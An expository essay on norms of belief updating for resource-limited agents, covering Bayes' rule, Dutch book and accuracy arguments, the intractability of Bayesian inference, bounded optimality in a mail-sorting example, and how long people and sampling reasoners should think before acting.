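# Reasoning norms for artificial agents with limited resources and different tasks

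## Updating rules and the limits of real reasoners

An updating rule takes an agent's old beliefs and a new piece of evidence and returns new beliefs. The standard one in philosophy, statistics and much of computer science is Bayes' rule. It is central to Bayesian epistemology, a theory of rational belief in which beliefs come in degrees that obey the laws of probability. The theory describes an ideal agent with unlimited time, memory and computing power. People and computers have limited amounts of all three, so they cannot follow the rule exactly in a world with many interacting unknowns. Bounded rationality is the study of what it means to reason well under such limits.

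### Credences and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 (certainty that a statement is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). An agent's credences obey the probability axioms if they meet two conditions. First, the agent has credence 1 in every logical truth and 0 in every contradiction. Second, if two statements cannot both be true, its credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of its credences in each. If such an agent has credence 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow, it must have credence 0.3 that it will not.

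Bayes' rule, which philosophers also call conditionalization, concerns change over time. Suppose an agent has credences c and then learns a statement E with certainty, and nothing beyond E. Its new credence in any hypothesis H should equal its old credence in H conditional on E:

c_new(H) = c(H | E) = c(H & E) / c(E), provided that c(E) is above 0.

In effect, the agent throws out every possibility that the evidence excludes and rescales its credences in the rest so that they again add up to 1. The agent's credences before the evidence are its prior, and those after are its posterior.

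A small game shows the arithmetic. Urn A holds 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B holds 15 black and 25 white. A fair coin picks the urn, and the agent draws one ball without knowing which urn it came from. The ball is black. The likelihood of that evidence, meaning its probability if a given hypothesis is true, is 3/4 for urn A and 3/8 for urn B. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives:

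- urn A and a black ball: 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8
- urn B and a black ball: 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16
- a black ball from either urn: 3/8 + 3/16 = 9/16

The posterior for urn A is 3/8 divided by 9/16, which is 2/3. A white ball would have lowered it to 2/7. The two possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities of 9/16 and 7/16, average to the prior of 1/2. An agent that follows the rule therefore cannot expect, on average, to become more confident in urn A.

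### The Dutch book argument

One argument for why an agent should move to 2/3, rather than to 0.6 or 0.8, is based on betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers individually fair but that together lose the agent money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 used the idea to defend the probability axioms. In a simple case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent has credence 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation, so it will pay 51 cents for a $1 ticket on each. The agent spends $1.02 but gets back only $1, because exactly one ticket pays.

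David Lewis extended the argument to changes of belief, and Paul Teller published the result in 1973. Take an agent in the urn game that plans to overreact, so that a black ball will raise its credence in urn A to 0.8. A bookmaker who knows the plan can profit from three trades, each at a price that the agent finds fair when it trades:

| Trade | Black ball, urn A | Black ball, urn B | White ball |
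|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draw, the agent sells for $20 a ticket that pays $30 on urn A; a white ball voids the sale | −$10.00 | +$20.00 | $0.00 |
| Before the draw, the agent buys for $2.25 a ticket that pays $4 on a black ball | +$1.75 | +$1.75 | −$2.25 |
| After a black ball, the agent buys for $24 a ticket that pays $30 on urn A | +$6.00 | −$24.00 | no trade |
| Total | −$2.25 | −$2.25 | −$2.25 |

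The agent sells at a price based on 2/3 and buys back at a price based on 0.8, and the side bet on a black ball ensures that it loses money in every outcome. If the agent plans to underreact, the bookmaker makes the opposite trades.

*What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* (Pettigrew, 2019) states the general theorem for agents whose updating rule returns exactly one posterior for each possible piece of evidence. If the rule departs from Bayes' rule, there is a pair of decisions, one before the evidence and one after, in which the agent's credences require options that leave it worse off in every possible case than other options open to it would. If the agent follows Bayes' rule, no such pair exists. The theorem assumes that the agent learns a statement with certainty and that the statement belongs to a known partition, a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true.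 The agent must already have a credence in each possibility, value every extra dollar equally, and always pick the option with the highest expected value.

The Dutch book argument for Bayes' rule depends heavily on the condition about exactly one posterior. Pettigrew's example is a meteorologist who knows that a hurricane has struck one of four towns, with credences of 60% for Panama City, 20% for Pensacola, 15% for Mobile and 5% for Biloxi. If she learns that it struck in Florida, where the first two towns are, she should move to 75% and 25% under Bayes' rule. Suppose her rule instead permits either 70% and 30% or 80% and 20%, without specifying which, and permits the same two splits between Mobile and Biloxi if she learns "not Florida". She never adopts the Bayesian posterior, yet no bookmaker can exploit her, because her prior is still a weighted average of her possible posteriors. If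 such rules are allowed, the Dutch book argument shows only that she must become certain of what she has learned. This matters for machines because many programs update by random sampling and return slightly different posteriors on different runs.

The theorem also counts only against an agent's plan for changing its beliefs. To fault an actual change of belief, one has to add that the agent knew which partition its evidence would come from, was obliged to make a plan, and was obliged to keep to it. Philosophers have denied each of these assumptions, and Pettigrew has denied the last. Dantas (2023), in *When the (Bayesian) Ideal Is Not Ideal*, reports Alan Hájek's further objection that whoever is open to a sure loss is also open to a sure gain. In the urn game, a bookmaker who reversed all three trades would give the agent $2.25. The sure loss is then perhaps best read as a sign that the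 agent values the same bet at two prices, whether or not it ever meets a bookmaker.

### The expected-accuracy argument

Some philosophers want to defend the rule without appealing to money, using only the aim of having beliefs close to the truth. The most popular measure of closeness is the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared gaps between an agent's credences and the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. A lower score means greater accuracy. With credence 1/2 in each urn, the agent scores (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 0.5 whichever urn it has. With the posterior of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, it scores about 0.22 if the urn is A and about 0.89 if it is B. A correct update can therefore leave an agent further from the truth, so the argument has to concern the accuracy the agent can expect before it sees the ball.

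For the Brier score the proof is short. Let p be the agent's old credence in a hypothesis conditional on the evidence, and let x be the credence that it plans to adopt when that evidence arrives. Its expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on x, so the penalty is smallest when x equals p, which is Bayes' rule. In the urn game, an agent that ignores the ball expects a score of 0.5. One that plans to jump to 0.8 on a black ball and update correctly on a white one expects about 0.449, and one that plans to follow Bayes' rule throughout expects about 0.429.

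Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved the general result in 2006. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the plans with the best expected accuracy, calculated with the agent's prior, are exactly those that follow Bayes' rule. The theorem holds for every "strictly proper" measure, which is one where an agent whose credences obey the axioms always expects those credences, and no others, to score best. This excludes some natural-looking measures, such as the plain gap between credence and truth value instead of its square. On that measure, an agent with credence 2/3 expects a gap of 4/9 if it keeps that credence and only 1/3 if it raises it to 1.

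The other assumptions, which resemble those of the betting argument, are that the evidence is certain, true and drawn from a known partition, and that the agent maximizes expected value. Changing these assumptions changes which rule the argument supports. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow showed that agents who give extra weight to bad outcomes should plan by a different rule. Miriam Schoenfield showed that when the evidence need not be true or come from a partition, the best plan is to conditionalize on the fact of having received it. A robot with a faulty sensor should thus update on "the sensor reported a wall" rather than "there is a wall". Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew's version of the argument applies to the actual update as well as the plan, but it assumes that the agent judges accuracy with its old credences over the cases the evidence leaves open. A critic of the rule might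 reject that assumption.

Dantas finds that both arguments also assume that a rational agent must maximize value at every moment, that the agent's own expectations measure value, and that the agent has an opinion on every statement that interests it. Simulated agents that violate these assumptions have sometimes done better than Bayesian ones. For a machine, though, the most serious omission is that both theorems compare posteriors, such as 2/3, without counting the time or memory needed to compute them.

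### Why exact updating is out of reach

This takes few resources in the urn game, but the requirement grows quickly. Suppose an agent's world consists of n yes-or-no questions. There are 2ⁿ ways to answer all of them, and a full set of credences assigns a number to each. Because the numbers add up to 1, the agent can work out the last from the others, so it has to store up to 2ⁿ − 1. That is 1,023 numbers for 10 questions and 1,073,741,823 for 30. At eight bytes each, 30 questions fill about 8.6 gigabytes, and 60 would fill about nine billion gigabytes. A diagnostic program that covers a few hundred diseases and symptoms would need far more.

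Logical consistency alone can raise the same difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* recounts Christopher Cherniak's example of a person with 140 logically independent beliefs who wants to know whether they can all be true together. The check runs to about 1.4 × 10⁴² items, which would occupy a very fast supercomputer for 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia calls the items pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs; the figure is the number of combinations of true and false.)

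Bayesian networks, used in artificial intelligence, are a partial remedy. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows point to each variable from its "parents", the few other variables that directly influence it. Each variable also has a small table of its probabilities given its parents. Thirty yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each need no more than 240 numbers. Shimony notes in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) that in many interesting cases the size of the description grows in line with the number of variables instead of exponentially.

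A compact description does not make updating quick, however. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in general Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a method that always solved it quickly would also yield a quick method for every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, where "quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Complexity theorists believe that no such method exists. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that the result holds because a network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle is to determine whether a formula can be made true by setting each of its letters to true or false. In the network, a fair coin sets each letter, and a final variable is true exactly when the formula is. The probability that the final variable is true is above 0 if and only if the puzzle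 has a solution, so a program that could always compute such probabilities quickly could solve all these puzzles quickly.

Even approximate answers are hard to compute in general, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993. Unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, no fast algorithm can guarantee a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 1/2. This is a low bar, since a program that always answers 0.5 is never off by more than 1/2. According to Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, the proof needs only one piece of evidence and at most three parents per variable. Under assumptions that complexity theorists widely accept, the result also applies to randomized algorithms that are allowed to fail occasionally.

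Kwisthout's survey also identifies conditioning on evidence as the source of the difficulty. Before any evidence comes in, a program can easily estimate a probability to within a modest absolute error by simulating the network many times and counting the outcomes. The simplest way to condition on evidence is to discard every simulated run that disagrees with what the agent has observed. If the observation had a prior probability of one in a million, only about one run in a million is usable. This method therefore needs the most computation when the evidence is surprising, which is often the evidence an agent most needs to take in.

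These results concern the worst case in an unrestricted class of networks, and many real programs do Bayesian inference every day. Exact inference is quick if the network's connections are sparse in a technical sense ("bounded tree-width") and each variable has few possible values. Huggins describes another tractable case, in which no variable is close to being fully determined by its parents and a randomized algorithm gives good estimates. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, object on these grounds to psychologists who conclude that the brain must approximate Bayesian reasoning because exact Bayesian reasoning is too hard for it. They argue that approximation alone does not make the task feasible in general. Restricting the problems the reasoner faces does, and a theorist who relies on such a restriction should state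 it. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes?*, goes further and finds problems with three different readings of the claim that a mind approximates Bayes' rule by running some other computation. "Get as close to Bayes as you can" is therefore poor guidance for an engineer, at least until someone specifies how to measure closeness and over which problems.

### Four responses

Herbert Simon, the economist and computer scientist who named bounded rationality, shifted attention from the answer an agent reaches to how the agent reaches it. He called behavior "procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation" (quoted in Thorstad, *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*). His best-known proposal is satisficing, in which an agent searches only until it finds an option that is good enough. An agent can apply this to belief by refining a credence only until it is precise enough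 for the decision at hand.

The British statistician I. J. Good described a "type II" rationality, in which an agent maximizes expected utility after accounting for the time and effort of its own thinking, which "type I" rationality ignores. Deciding how much to think also takes thought, so the agent has to stop this accounting at some point. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, developed a similar idea for medical software. He divided the value of running a program into the benefit of better information and the drawbacks of the inference, such as a physician's delay in treating a patient. When delay does serious harm, he argued, a rough heuristic can have a higher expected value than the full calculation, and becomes the "preferred choice" even of devout Bayesians.

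Resource rationality, a more recent program in cognitive science, applies this trade-off to whole methods of reasoning. A method is resource-rational if it best balances the quality of its results against the resources its computation uses. In the urn game, following Bayes' rule lowers the expected Brier score from 0.5 to about 0.429. If the calculation took so long that the harm from the delay outweighed this improvement of 0.071, an agent would do better to keep its probability at 1/2. Bounded optimality, a closely related approach, compares whole programs that could run on the same machine.

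Ecological rationality is the fit between a reasoning method and the environment in which it is used. Simon compared human rationality to a pair of scissors, with the mind's limits as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has built a research program around the role of the environment. Its adherents see little sense in asking whether a shortcut is rational in general, because the best-known shortcuts do well in some environments and badly in others. They also argue that a simple rule sometimes predicts better than a complex one even when thinking takes no time or effort, because the complex rule has been fitted to chance patterns in the data. This differs from Good's view that the reason to think less is the time and effort thinking takes.

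### Task profiles, beliefs and procedures

Each of these approaches makes the right method depend on the agent's work as well as on its hardware. An agent's task profile consists of its deadlines, the harm done by each kind of error, the evidence available and the range of situations it meets. Horvitz, who consulted physicians in both tissue pathology and intensive care, stressed that the harm done by delay varies with the stakes and urgency of the decision. A program that reads tissue slides may have an hour for a hard case. One that monitors an intensive-care patient may have a minute, and missing an emergency does far more harm than raising a false alarm. The two programs could need different updating rules even if they ran on identical computers with identical priors.

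An epistemic norm is a standard for how an agent ought to form, hold or revise beliefs. Disputes about bounded agents easily go wrong when norms for beliefs are confused with norms for procedures. Bayes' rule in its usual form is a norm for beliefs. It relates an agent's credences before the evidence to those after it, and places no constraint on how the agent gets from one to the other or how long that takes. A norm for procedures covers which calculation to run, how much of the evidence to use and when to stop. Suppose an agent under a tight deadline uses a quick rule in the urn game and arrives at a credence of 0.7. That credence is wrong by 1/30, but the procedure that produced it may be beyond criticism if no other would have served the agent better in the time it had.

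Accounts differ on what follows for the belief itself. Simon judged a belief by the process that produced it, so a credence that violates Bayes' rule can be fully rational if it came from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad works with a weaker view that judges the belief and the process separately. On this view, the credence may fall short, but the agent could have avoided the shortfall only by reasoning wastefully. Defenders of ideal norms can accept the weaker view and add that limits excuse a reasoner without lowering the standard.

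For an agent's designer, evaluating updating procedures is more pressing than evaluating credences, because the designer chooses the program and the credences follow from it. Which updating rule is best for an agent with particular hardware and a particular mix of tasks? If the answer varies between agents, should artificial agents follow the same epistemic norms as humans?

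## A mail-sorting machine judged by its program

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian proved which program is best for a simple mail-sorting machine. The paper mostly concerns actions rather than credences, but its exact definition of bounded optimality also applies to updating rules with little change.

### Programs, machines and environments

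In their framework, an environment is a set of possible world states, with rules for how the agent's actions change the state and what the agent can observe. An agent function specifies what the agent does at each moment, given everything it has observed so far. Doing nothing while calculating counts as an action. A machine is a fixed device that runs programs at a limited speed. A program running on a machine produces an agent function. The same program produces different agent functions on different chips, because a slow chip may still be calculating when a fast one has already acted.

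The designer supplies a utility function, which scores the resulting history of the world, and a probability for each environment the agent might meet. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of running program l on machine M in the class of environments E. The bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all programs l that M can run,

where "argmax" means the program that gives V its highest value. Perfect rationality takes the same maximum over all agent functions, including those that no program on M could produce. A perfectly rational chess player, for example, would find the best move without using any time on its clock. A real computer could in principle search the game to its end and find the right move, but Russell and Subramanian remark that this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and the computer would lose on time. They call this property calculative rationality: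 the program eventually returns the choice that was right when it began to deliberate.

Bounded optimality avoids both problems by definition. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs. Because that number is finite, at least one program has the best expected score under tournament rules. The definition applies even if nobody knows which program that is.

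### The mail sorter

Russell, in *Defining Intelligence*, recommends starting with very restricted machines and environments, for which researchers can find the best program. One example is a mail sorter that scans the zip code on an envelope and sends the envelope to a delivery bin or a reject bin. The next letter arrives at a random time, and the machine would jam if the previous one were still in the way. In the model, a signal marks the new letter's arrival and the machine immediately sorts the previous letter using the best answer it has, so jams never happen. The machine scores 1 for a letter in the right bin, 0 for a letter in the wrong bin, and some fixed amount that is at least 0 for a rejected letter.

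The machine has a set of components, which could be neural networks of different sizes. Each has a run time t and a quality q, the probability that it reads the zip code correctly. Rejection counts as a component with a run time of zero. A program is a fixed sequence of components, which the machine runs one after another on the same image. At the deadline, the machine uses the output of the highest-quality component that has finished.

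If the deadline is known, the best program is the single most accurate component that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second lowers the score by a fixed amount c, the best program is again a single component, the one with the highest q − ct, where q is its accuracy and t is its running time. A sequence of components can do better only when the deadline is uncertain.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with three components. Call them Fast (quality 0.2, 2 seconds), Medium (0.5, 5 seconds) and Slow (0.7, 7 seconds), and suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. A component adds value only if it finishes before the deadline, and the value it adds is its improvement on the best answer so far. Running Fast and then Medium is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.8 + (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.25.

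| Program | Finishing times in seconds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 | 0.21 |
| Fast, Medium | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| Fast, Slow | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
| Medium, Slow | 5, 12 (too late) | 0.25 |

They give "Fast, Medium" as the optimal sequence, but it only ties with Medium alone. Running Fast first gives an answer if the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds, which adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. It also delays Medium by 2 seconds, which subtracts 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If Fast were right 30% of the time, the sequence would be worth 0.30 and Medium alone would still be worth 0.25.

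In general, some optimal program runs its components in increasing order of quality, because the machine never uses a worse answer that arrives after a better one. It can also end with the most accurate component of all, which delays nothing in that position. This still leaves 2ⁿ possible programs for n components, or about a trillion for 40. The designer can avoid checking them all by building up the best program with a recurrence:

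S(i, t) = max over k of [S(k, t − tᵢ) + (qᵢ − qₖ)(1 − P(t))].

Here S(i, t) is the value of the best sequence that ends with component i at time t, and P(t) is the probability that the deadline has come by then. For 40 networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds, the calculation takes on the order of a million steps.

Russell and Subramanian simulated such a set of 40 networks. They assumed that a network with run time t reads a zip code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% for one second and 99% for five. At the best setting, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as they made the arrival times more variable. The size of the gain depends on the assumed accuracy curve, because the simulation used no real envelopes.

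The designer does not need to know the components' exact qualities either. Suppose each learned component's quality is within ε of the best possible for its run time, and each estimate of quality is within δ of the true value. Then the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2δ.

The proof of optimality covers only fixed sequences of separate components. A design in which a later network reused an earlier network's computations might do better. Results as complete as this one are also rare. In *The Algorithmic Mind*, Icard (2014) knew of no proof of optimality outside similarly simple settings.

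### Unknown deadlines

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, because a slightly faster chip can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has it if there is a constant k such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n above some threshold.

Here n measures the complexity of the environment, V* is a program's worst result in environments of that complexity, and kM is the same machine made k times faster. In their words, such a program is "basically along the right lines" and only needs better hardware.

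They use this property to handle the case where the designer does not know how the deadlines are distributed. The designer picks a unit of time shorter than any component's run time. The machine runs the best program for a deadline of 1 unit, then the best for 2 units, then for 4, 8 and so on, and uses its best answer when the signal comes. They prove that this "universal" program, on a machine four times faster, is at every moment at least as good as any program tailored to the true distribution would be on the original machine. If the programs in the separate rounds are themselves only asymptotically optimal, the required speedup is four times the largest of their constants.

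For any moment t, the first round designed for a deadline of t or later lasts less than 2t, because the rounds double in length. All the earlier rounds together are shorter than this one, so it ends before 4t on the original machine and before t on the faster one. Its program was the best available for a deadline of t or later, so no rival on the original machine can have a better answer at t.

With the three components above, the first round is empty, the second and third run Fast, and the fourth runs Slow. On the faster machine, Slow finishes in under 3 seconds. On the original machine, it would finish after 11 seconds, too late for any deadline, and the universal program would be worth 0.16 instead of 0.25. The theorem therefore requires a faster machine to make up for not knowing the deadlines. The program also needs a signal that time is up or, where the deadline or the penalty for elapsed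 time is fixed, a target quality at which to stop. The proof does not cover random deadlines without a signal.

### From programs to beliefs

Good's type II rationality already accounted for the time and effort of thinking. In 1987, Horvitz built on such work with a criterion for choosing between inference methods, which he called "bounded optimality". A system meets it by choosing the available method or sequence of methods with the highest expected value, after allowing for the time and computation that inference uses.

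In Horvitz's main example, a program in an intensive-care unit needs the probability that a patient has a certain respiratory condition, given the symptoms. Random simulation of the full Bayesian network starts slowly but eventually gives a precise estimate. A simplified network gives a usable estimate sooner but then improves less. Simulation is the better choice at first, but if the patient suddenly shows signs of poor oxygenation, the simplified network does better. If blood pressure collapses, the best choice may be a stored default rule that requires almost no calculation. Horvitz made these comparisons with illustrative curves, not clinical data. They show how the best way to form a belief can change even when the evidence supports the same conclusion and only the harm from delay is different.

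Horvitz's system picks a method for each problem as it arises, while Russell and Subramanian pick a whole program in advance. When their approach is applied to belief, a belief or an update counts as good only as part of the program that does best on a given machine in a given environment. To turn this into a norm for credences, a designer could define utility as accuracy, measured for instance by the Brier score at the moment someone needs the credence. Bayes' rule is then one candidate among many, and the best one if the machine can run it in time.

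An agent might even do without anything recognizable as a credence. Icard considers one that must estimate an unseen quantity from a noisy reading D. The quantity follows a bell curve with mean μ and precision τ₁ (one divided by the variance), and the error in the reading follows another with precision τ₂. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is

(τ₁μ + τ₂D) / (τ₁ + τ₂),

which is a straight line of the form a + bD. Icard simulated an agent that merely learned a and b from experience. After about 100,000 trials with a slow learning rate, it performed as well as an agent that did the Bayesian calculation, although it stored no prior and no likelihoods.

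If the task never changes, bounded optimality gives no reason to prefer the Bayesian agent, and a small saving in computation would favor the simpler one. If the goal changes, the simpler agent has to learn a new line, while an agent that represents its probabilities and goals separately can combine the old probabilities with the new goal. The case for building in Bayesian machinery is therefore strongest for agents that face varied tasks.

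The designer still assigns probabilities to environments and maximizes expected utility, so the classical standard applies to the choice of program even where it no longer applies to each update.

### Deciding how to decide

Choosing an inference method takes time too. If a medical program spends a second choosing between simulation and the simplified network, perhaps it should have spent less, but working that out would take even longer. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates this regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Because thinking takes effort, a full description of the person's problem should include the choice of how to think about savings, then the choice of how to make that choice, and so on without end. Each fuller problem is harder than the last and less like any that a limited reasoner faces.

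Horvitz recognized the difficulty and accepted that designers would have to limit higher-level reasoning, setting the limits by experiment or rule of thumb. Russell and Subramanian instead have a designer work out the sequence of networks beforehand, so the mail sorter never deliberates about which one to run. The effort of designing the sequence is spread over every letter the machine sorts.

Designers also have limited time. The reply works well when the job repeats and the possible programs are few enough to search. For chess, the definition implies that a best program exists but gives no practical way to find it. Icard compares this kind of standard to the shortest path through a maze. Someone entering for the first time is able to walk it, but advice to take it is useless to a person who doesn't know where it is. Bounded optimality is therefore easier to defend as a standard for judging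 programs than as advice to the agent or its designer.

Some agents face problems so varied that they have to reason about their own reasoning. Icard proposes giving these agents a monitor that runs after each step of thought and returns only "think" or "act". The monitor works like a reflex and doesn't deliberate, so the regress stops there. Stopping rules for sampling and for language-model reasoning can serve as this monitor. The proposal depends on the monitor being reasonably accurate and using little computation, and Icard left testing it to future work.

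Other theorists have tried to solve the whole infinite hierarchy at once. Thorstad reports a result by Philippe Mongin that such a solution exists only if the agent's deliberation leads to the same action in every state of the world, which means the agent would ignore its evidence. Thorstad argues that nobody needs a joint solution. How to act, how to deliberate and how to choose a way of deliberating are separate, well-posed problems, and limited agents probably face only the first few. At higher levels, the right answer may be not to think. This approach avoids an infinite calculation, but a designer still has to find out how much second-level thinking is worth doing.

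### Good programs with bad steps

Even the best program will sometimes produce a step that looks irrational. A stored default rule may lead a medical program to treat a patient for a condition that the available readings make unlikely. Thorstad gives the example of a traveler who books the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of a conference, has three stars and includes breakfast. This rule is often sensible, but it can lead her to pass up an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation isn't worth the effort.

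One way out is Simon's view that behavior is rational if appropriate deliberation produced it, which would make the traveler's booking rational. Thorstad objects with a puzzle about belief. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people conclude that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In experiments, people take longer and feel less sure on such puzzles than on versions without the trap, which suggests that they are monitoring their own thinking sensibly. Always overriding quick answers would take too much time and effort, so a good policy allows a few errors. Simon's view, extended to how people monitor their thinking, would imply that the answer "10 cents" is not irrational. Thorstad finds this implausible.

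Another option is to lower the standard, so that an act or belief is rational if it is good enough. But then a person could rationally refuse a higher price for her house, even if accepting it had no downside, because the lower price was good enough. The lower standard also fits badly with how people react to their mistakes. Someone who learns that the ball costs 5 cents gives up the old answer instead of defending it as good enough.

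Thorstad prefers to keep a maximizing standard and apply it separately to how a person deliberates and to what they then do. The time and effort of thinking count when we assess the traveler's way of choosing hotels, but not when we assess the booking itself. The traveler can therefore, without contradiction, deliberate rationally and book irrationally by taking a worse room.

Russell and Subramanian's definition is compatible with either Simon's view or Thorstad's, and a designer who accepts it would build the same mail sorter on both. But the way the sorter's program is scored gives some support to Thorstad's view. A network's quality is the proportion of zip codes it reads correctly, so the designer needs a standard for single readings before evaluating the program. That standard is truth, which is weaker than what a defender of Bayes' rule wants. A network may misread a sloppy 7 as a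 1 when the ink looks more like a 1. Calling that reading reasonable though false requires a further standard of what the evidence supports, which bounded optimality does not supply.

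## How long to think before answering: people and language models

The designer of Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter decides in advance how long it will think. People and language models answer too many kinds of question for a fixed schedule to suit them, so they need a stopping rule that depends on the question. Theorists of bounded rationality usually recommend comparing how much the next step of thinking would improve the answer with the time and other resources it would use.

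### The value of a computation

A driver is about to take a bridge into town when she wonders whether the tunnel would be faster. Working out the likely traffic would take her a minute. There is a one in four chance that she would find the tunnel to be ten minutes faster, and otherwise she would take the bridge as planned. Thinking would take one minute and save her 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 minutes on average, so she should do it. If the chance were one in twenty, it would save her only half a minute on average, so she should drive on without working it out.

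The value of a computation is this difference: the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computation. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, writes the resulting standard as a choice among computations. The agent should run the computation c that gives the highest value of

max over a of E_c[u(a)] − cost(c),

where E_c[u(a)] is the expected utility of action a according to the probabilities that c produces. The agent does not have those probabilities until it has run c, so in practice it must estimate beforehand how much c is likely to help.

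By this standard, a thought that could not change the driver's route is worth nothing to her, even if it would make her credences about the traffic much more accurate. A traffic forecaster's product is the credence itself, so her utility would be something like a good Brier score, and she could have reason to keep thinking long after the driver should have left.

### Deciding from a few samples

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, applied this idea to a reasoner that cannot calculate its whole posterior but can draw samples from it. Each sample is one imagined state of the world, and states come up in proportion to their posterior probability. The driver might imagine the traffic on one possible morning and note which route would be faster. The reasoner draws k samples and chooses the option that is best in most of them.

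Let p be the posterior probability that the better of two options is the right one, and let q be the probability that most of the k samples favor it. The reasoner then chooses correctly with probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

Suppose the likelier option is correct with probability p = 0.7. A reasoner with the full posterior would always pick that option and be right 70% of the time. A reasoner with a single sample would pick it with probability q = 0.7, so its chance of being right is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. That chance rises to about 0.61 with three samples and 0.65 with seven.

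Each sample also takes time that the reasoner could have spent on its next choice. The table below uses the time for one sample as its unit and applies when the only loss from a mistake is the time it took.

| Samples per choice | Chance of a correct choice | Correct choices per 1,000 units, if acting takes 10 units | Correct choices per 1,000 units, if acting takes 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a coin toss) | 0.500 | 50.0 | 5.00 |
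| 1 | 0.580 | 52.7 | 5.74 |
| 3 | 0.614 | 47.2 | 5.96 |
| 5 | 0.635 | 42.3 | 6.05 |
| 7 | 0.650 | 38.2 | 6.07 |
| 9 | 0.660 | 34.8 | 6.06 |

The reasoner does best with one sample if acting takes as long as 10 samples, and with seven if acting takes as long as 100. When acting takes as long as 100 samples, the reasoner makes about 0.006 correct choices in the time one sample takes, so it could make about 0.012 correct choices in the time two more samples take. Going from five samples to seven is worth that time because it adds 0.015 to the chance of being right, but going from seven to nine adds only 0.011. When acting takes as long as 10 samples, the reasoner could make 0.105 correct choices in the time it takes to draw two samples after the first, and those samples would add only 0.034 to its chance of being right.

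The table omits even numbers of samples because the extra sample doesn't improve accuracy. With two samples, the reasoner either gets the same answer twice or has to toss a coin, and its chance of being right is still 0.58. An agent that evaluates its thinking one step at a time would therefore stop after the first sample, even when acting takes 100 units and seven samples would be best. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes work by Frederick Callaway and colleagues that avoids this mistake by also counting the value of the later computations that each computation makes possible.

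The best number of samples also depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, the best number in the example rises from one to five at the faster pace and from seven to seventeen at the slower one.

A reasoner usually does not know p in advance. If every value between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely, tossing a coin is right 50% of the time, one sample 67% and the full posterior 75%, so the first sample closes two thirds of the gap. Under this assumption, and with equal gains and losses, Vul and colleagues found one sample to be best whenever acting takes less than about 10 times as long as sampling. They also tried rules that stop early when the samples agree. These earned slightly more when sampling was fast relative to acting, but on average they used about as many samples as the fixed rule. Choices among up to 32 options require more samples, as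 many as 75 when sampling is very fast relative to acting. Even so, accuracy under the best policy falls as the number of options grows.

People often behave as though they had drawn very few samples. In one common experiment, a participant repeatedly guesses which of two levers will pay. If one lever pays 70% of the time, always choosing it wins 70% of the time. Many people instead choose it on roughly 70% of trials, as they would if they based each choice on one sample. This wins only about 58% of the time. Vul and colleagues estimated the number of samples behind the choices in 25 such experiments and found that it rose with the money at stake (a correlation of 0.61). But the experiments also differed in many other ways, so this is only indirect evidence that a given person thinks longer when more depends on the answer.

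Noah Goodman and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern when more than 100 people sorted seven new items into two categories. The group's averages matched a Bayesian calculation over every possible sorting rule, but each person's seven answers seemed to come from only one or a few rules. Vul and colleagues do not extend this account to all thinking. People seem to use more of the posterior when they judge how likely something is, and they often come close to the Bayesian ideal in perception and movement.

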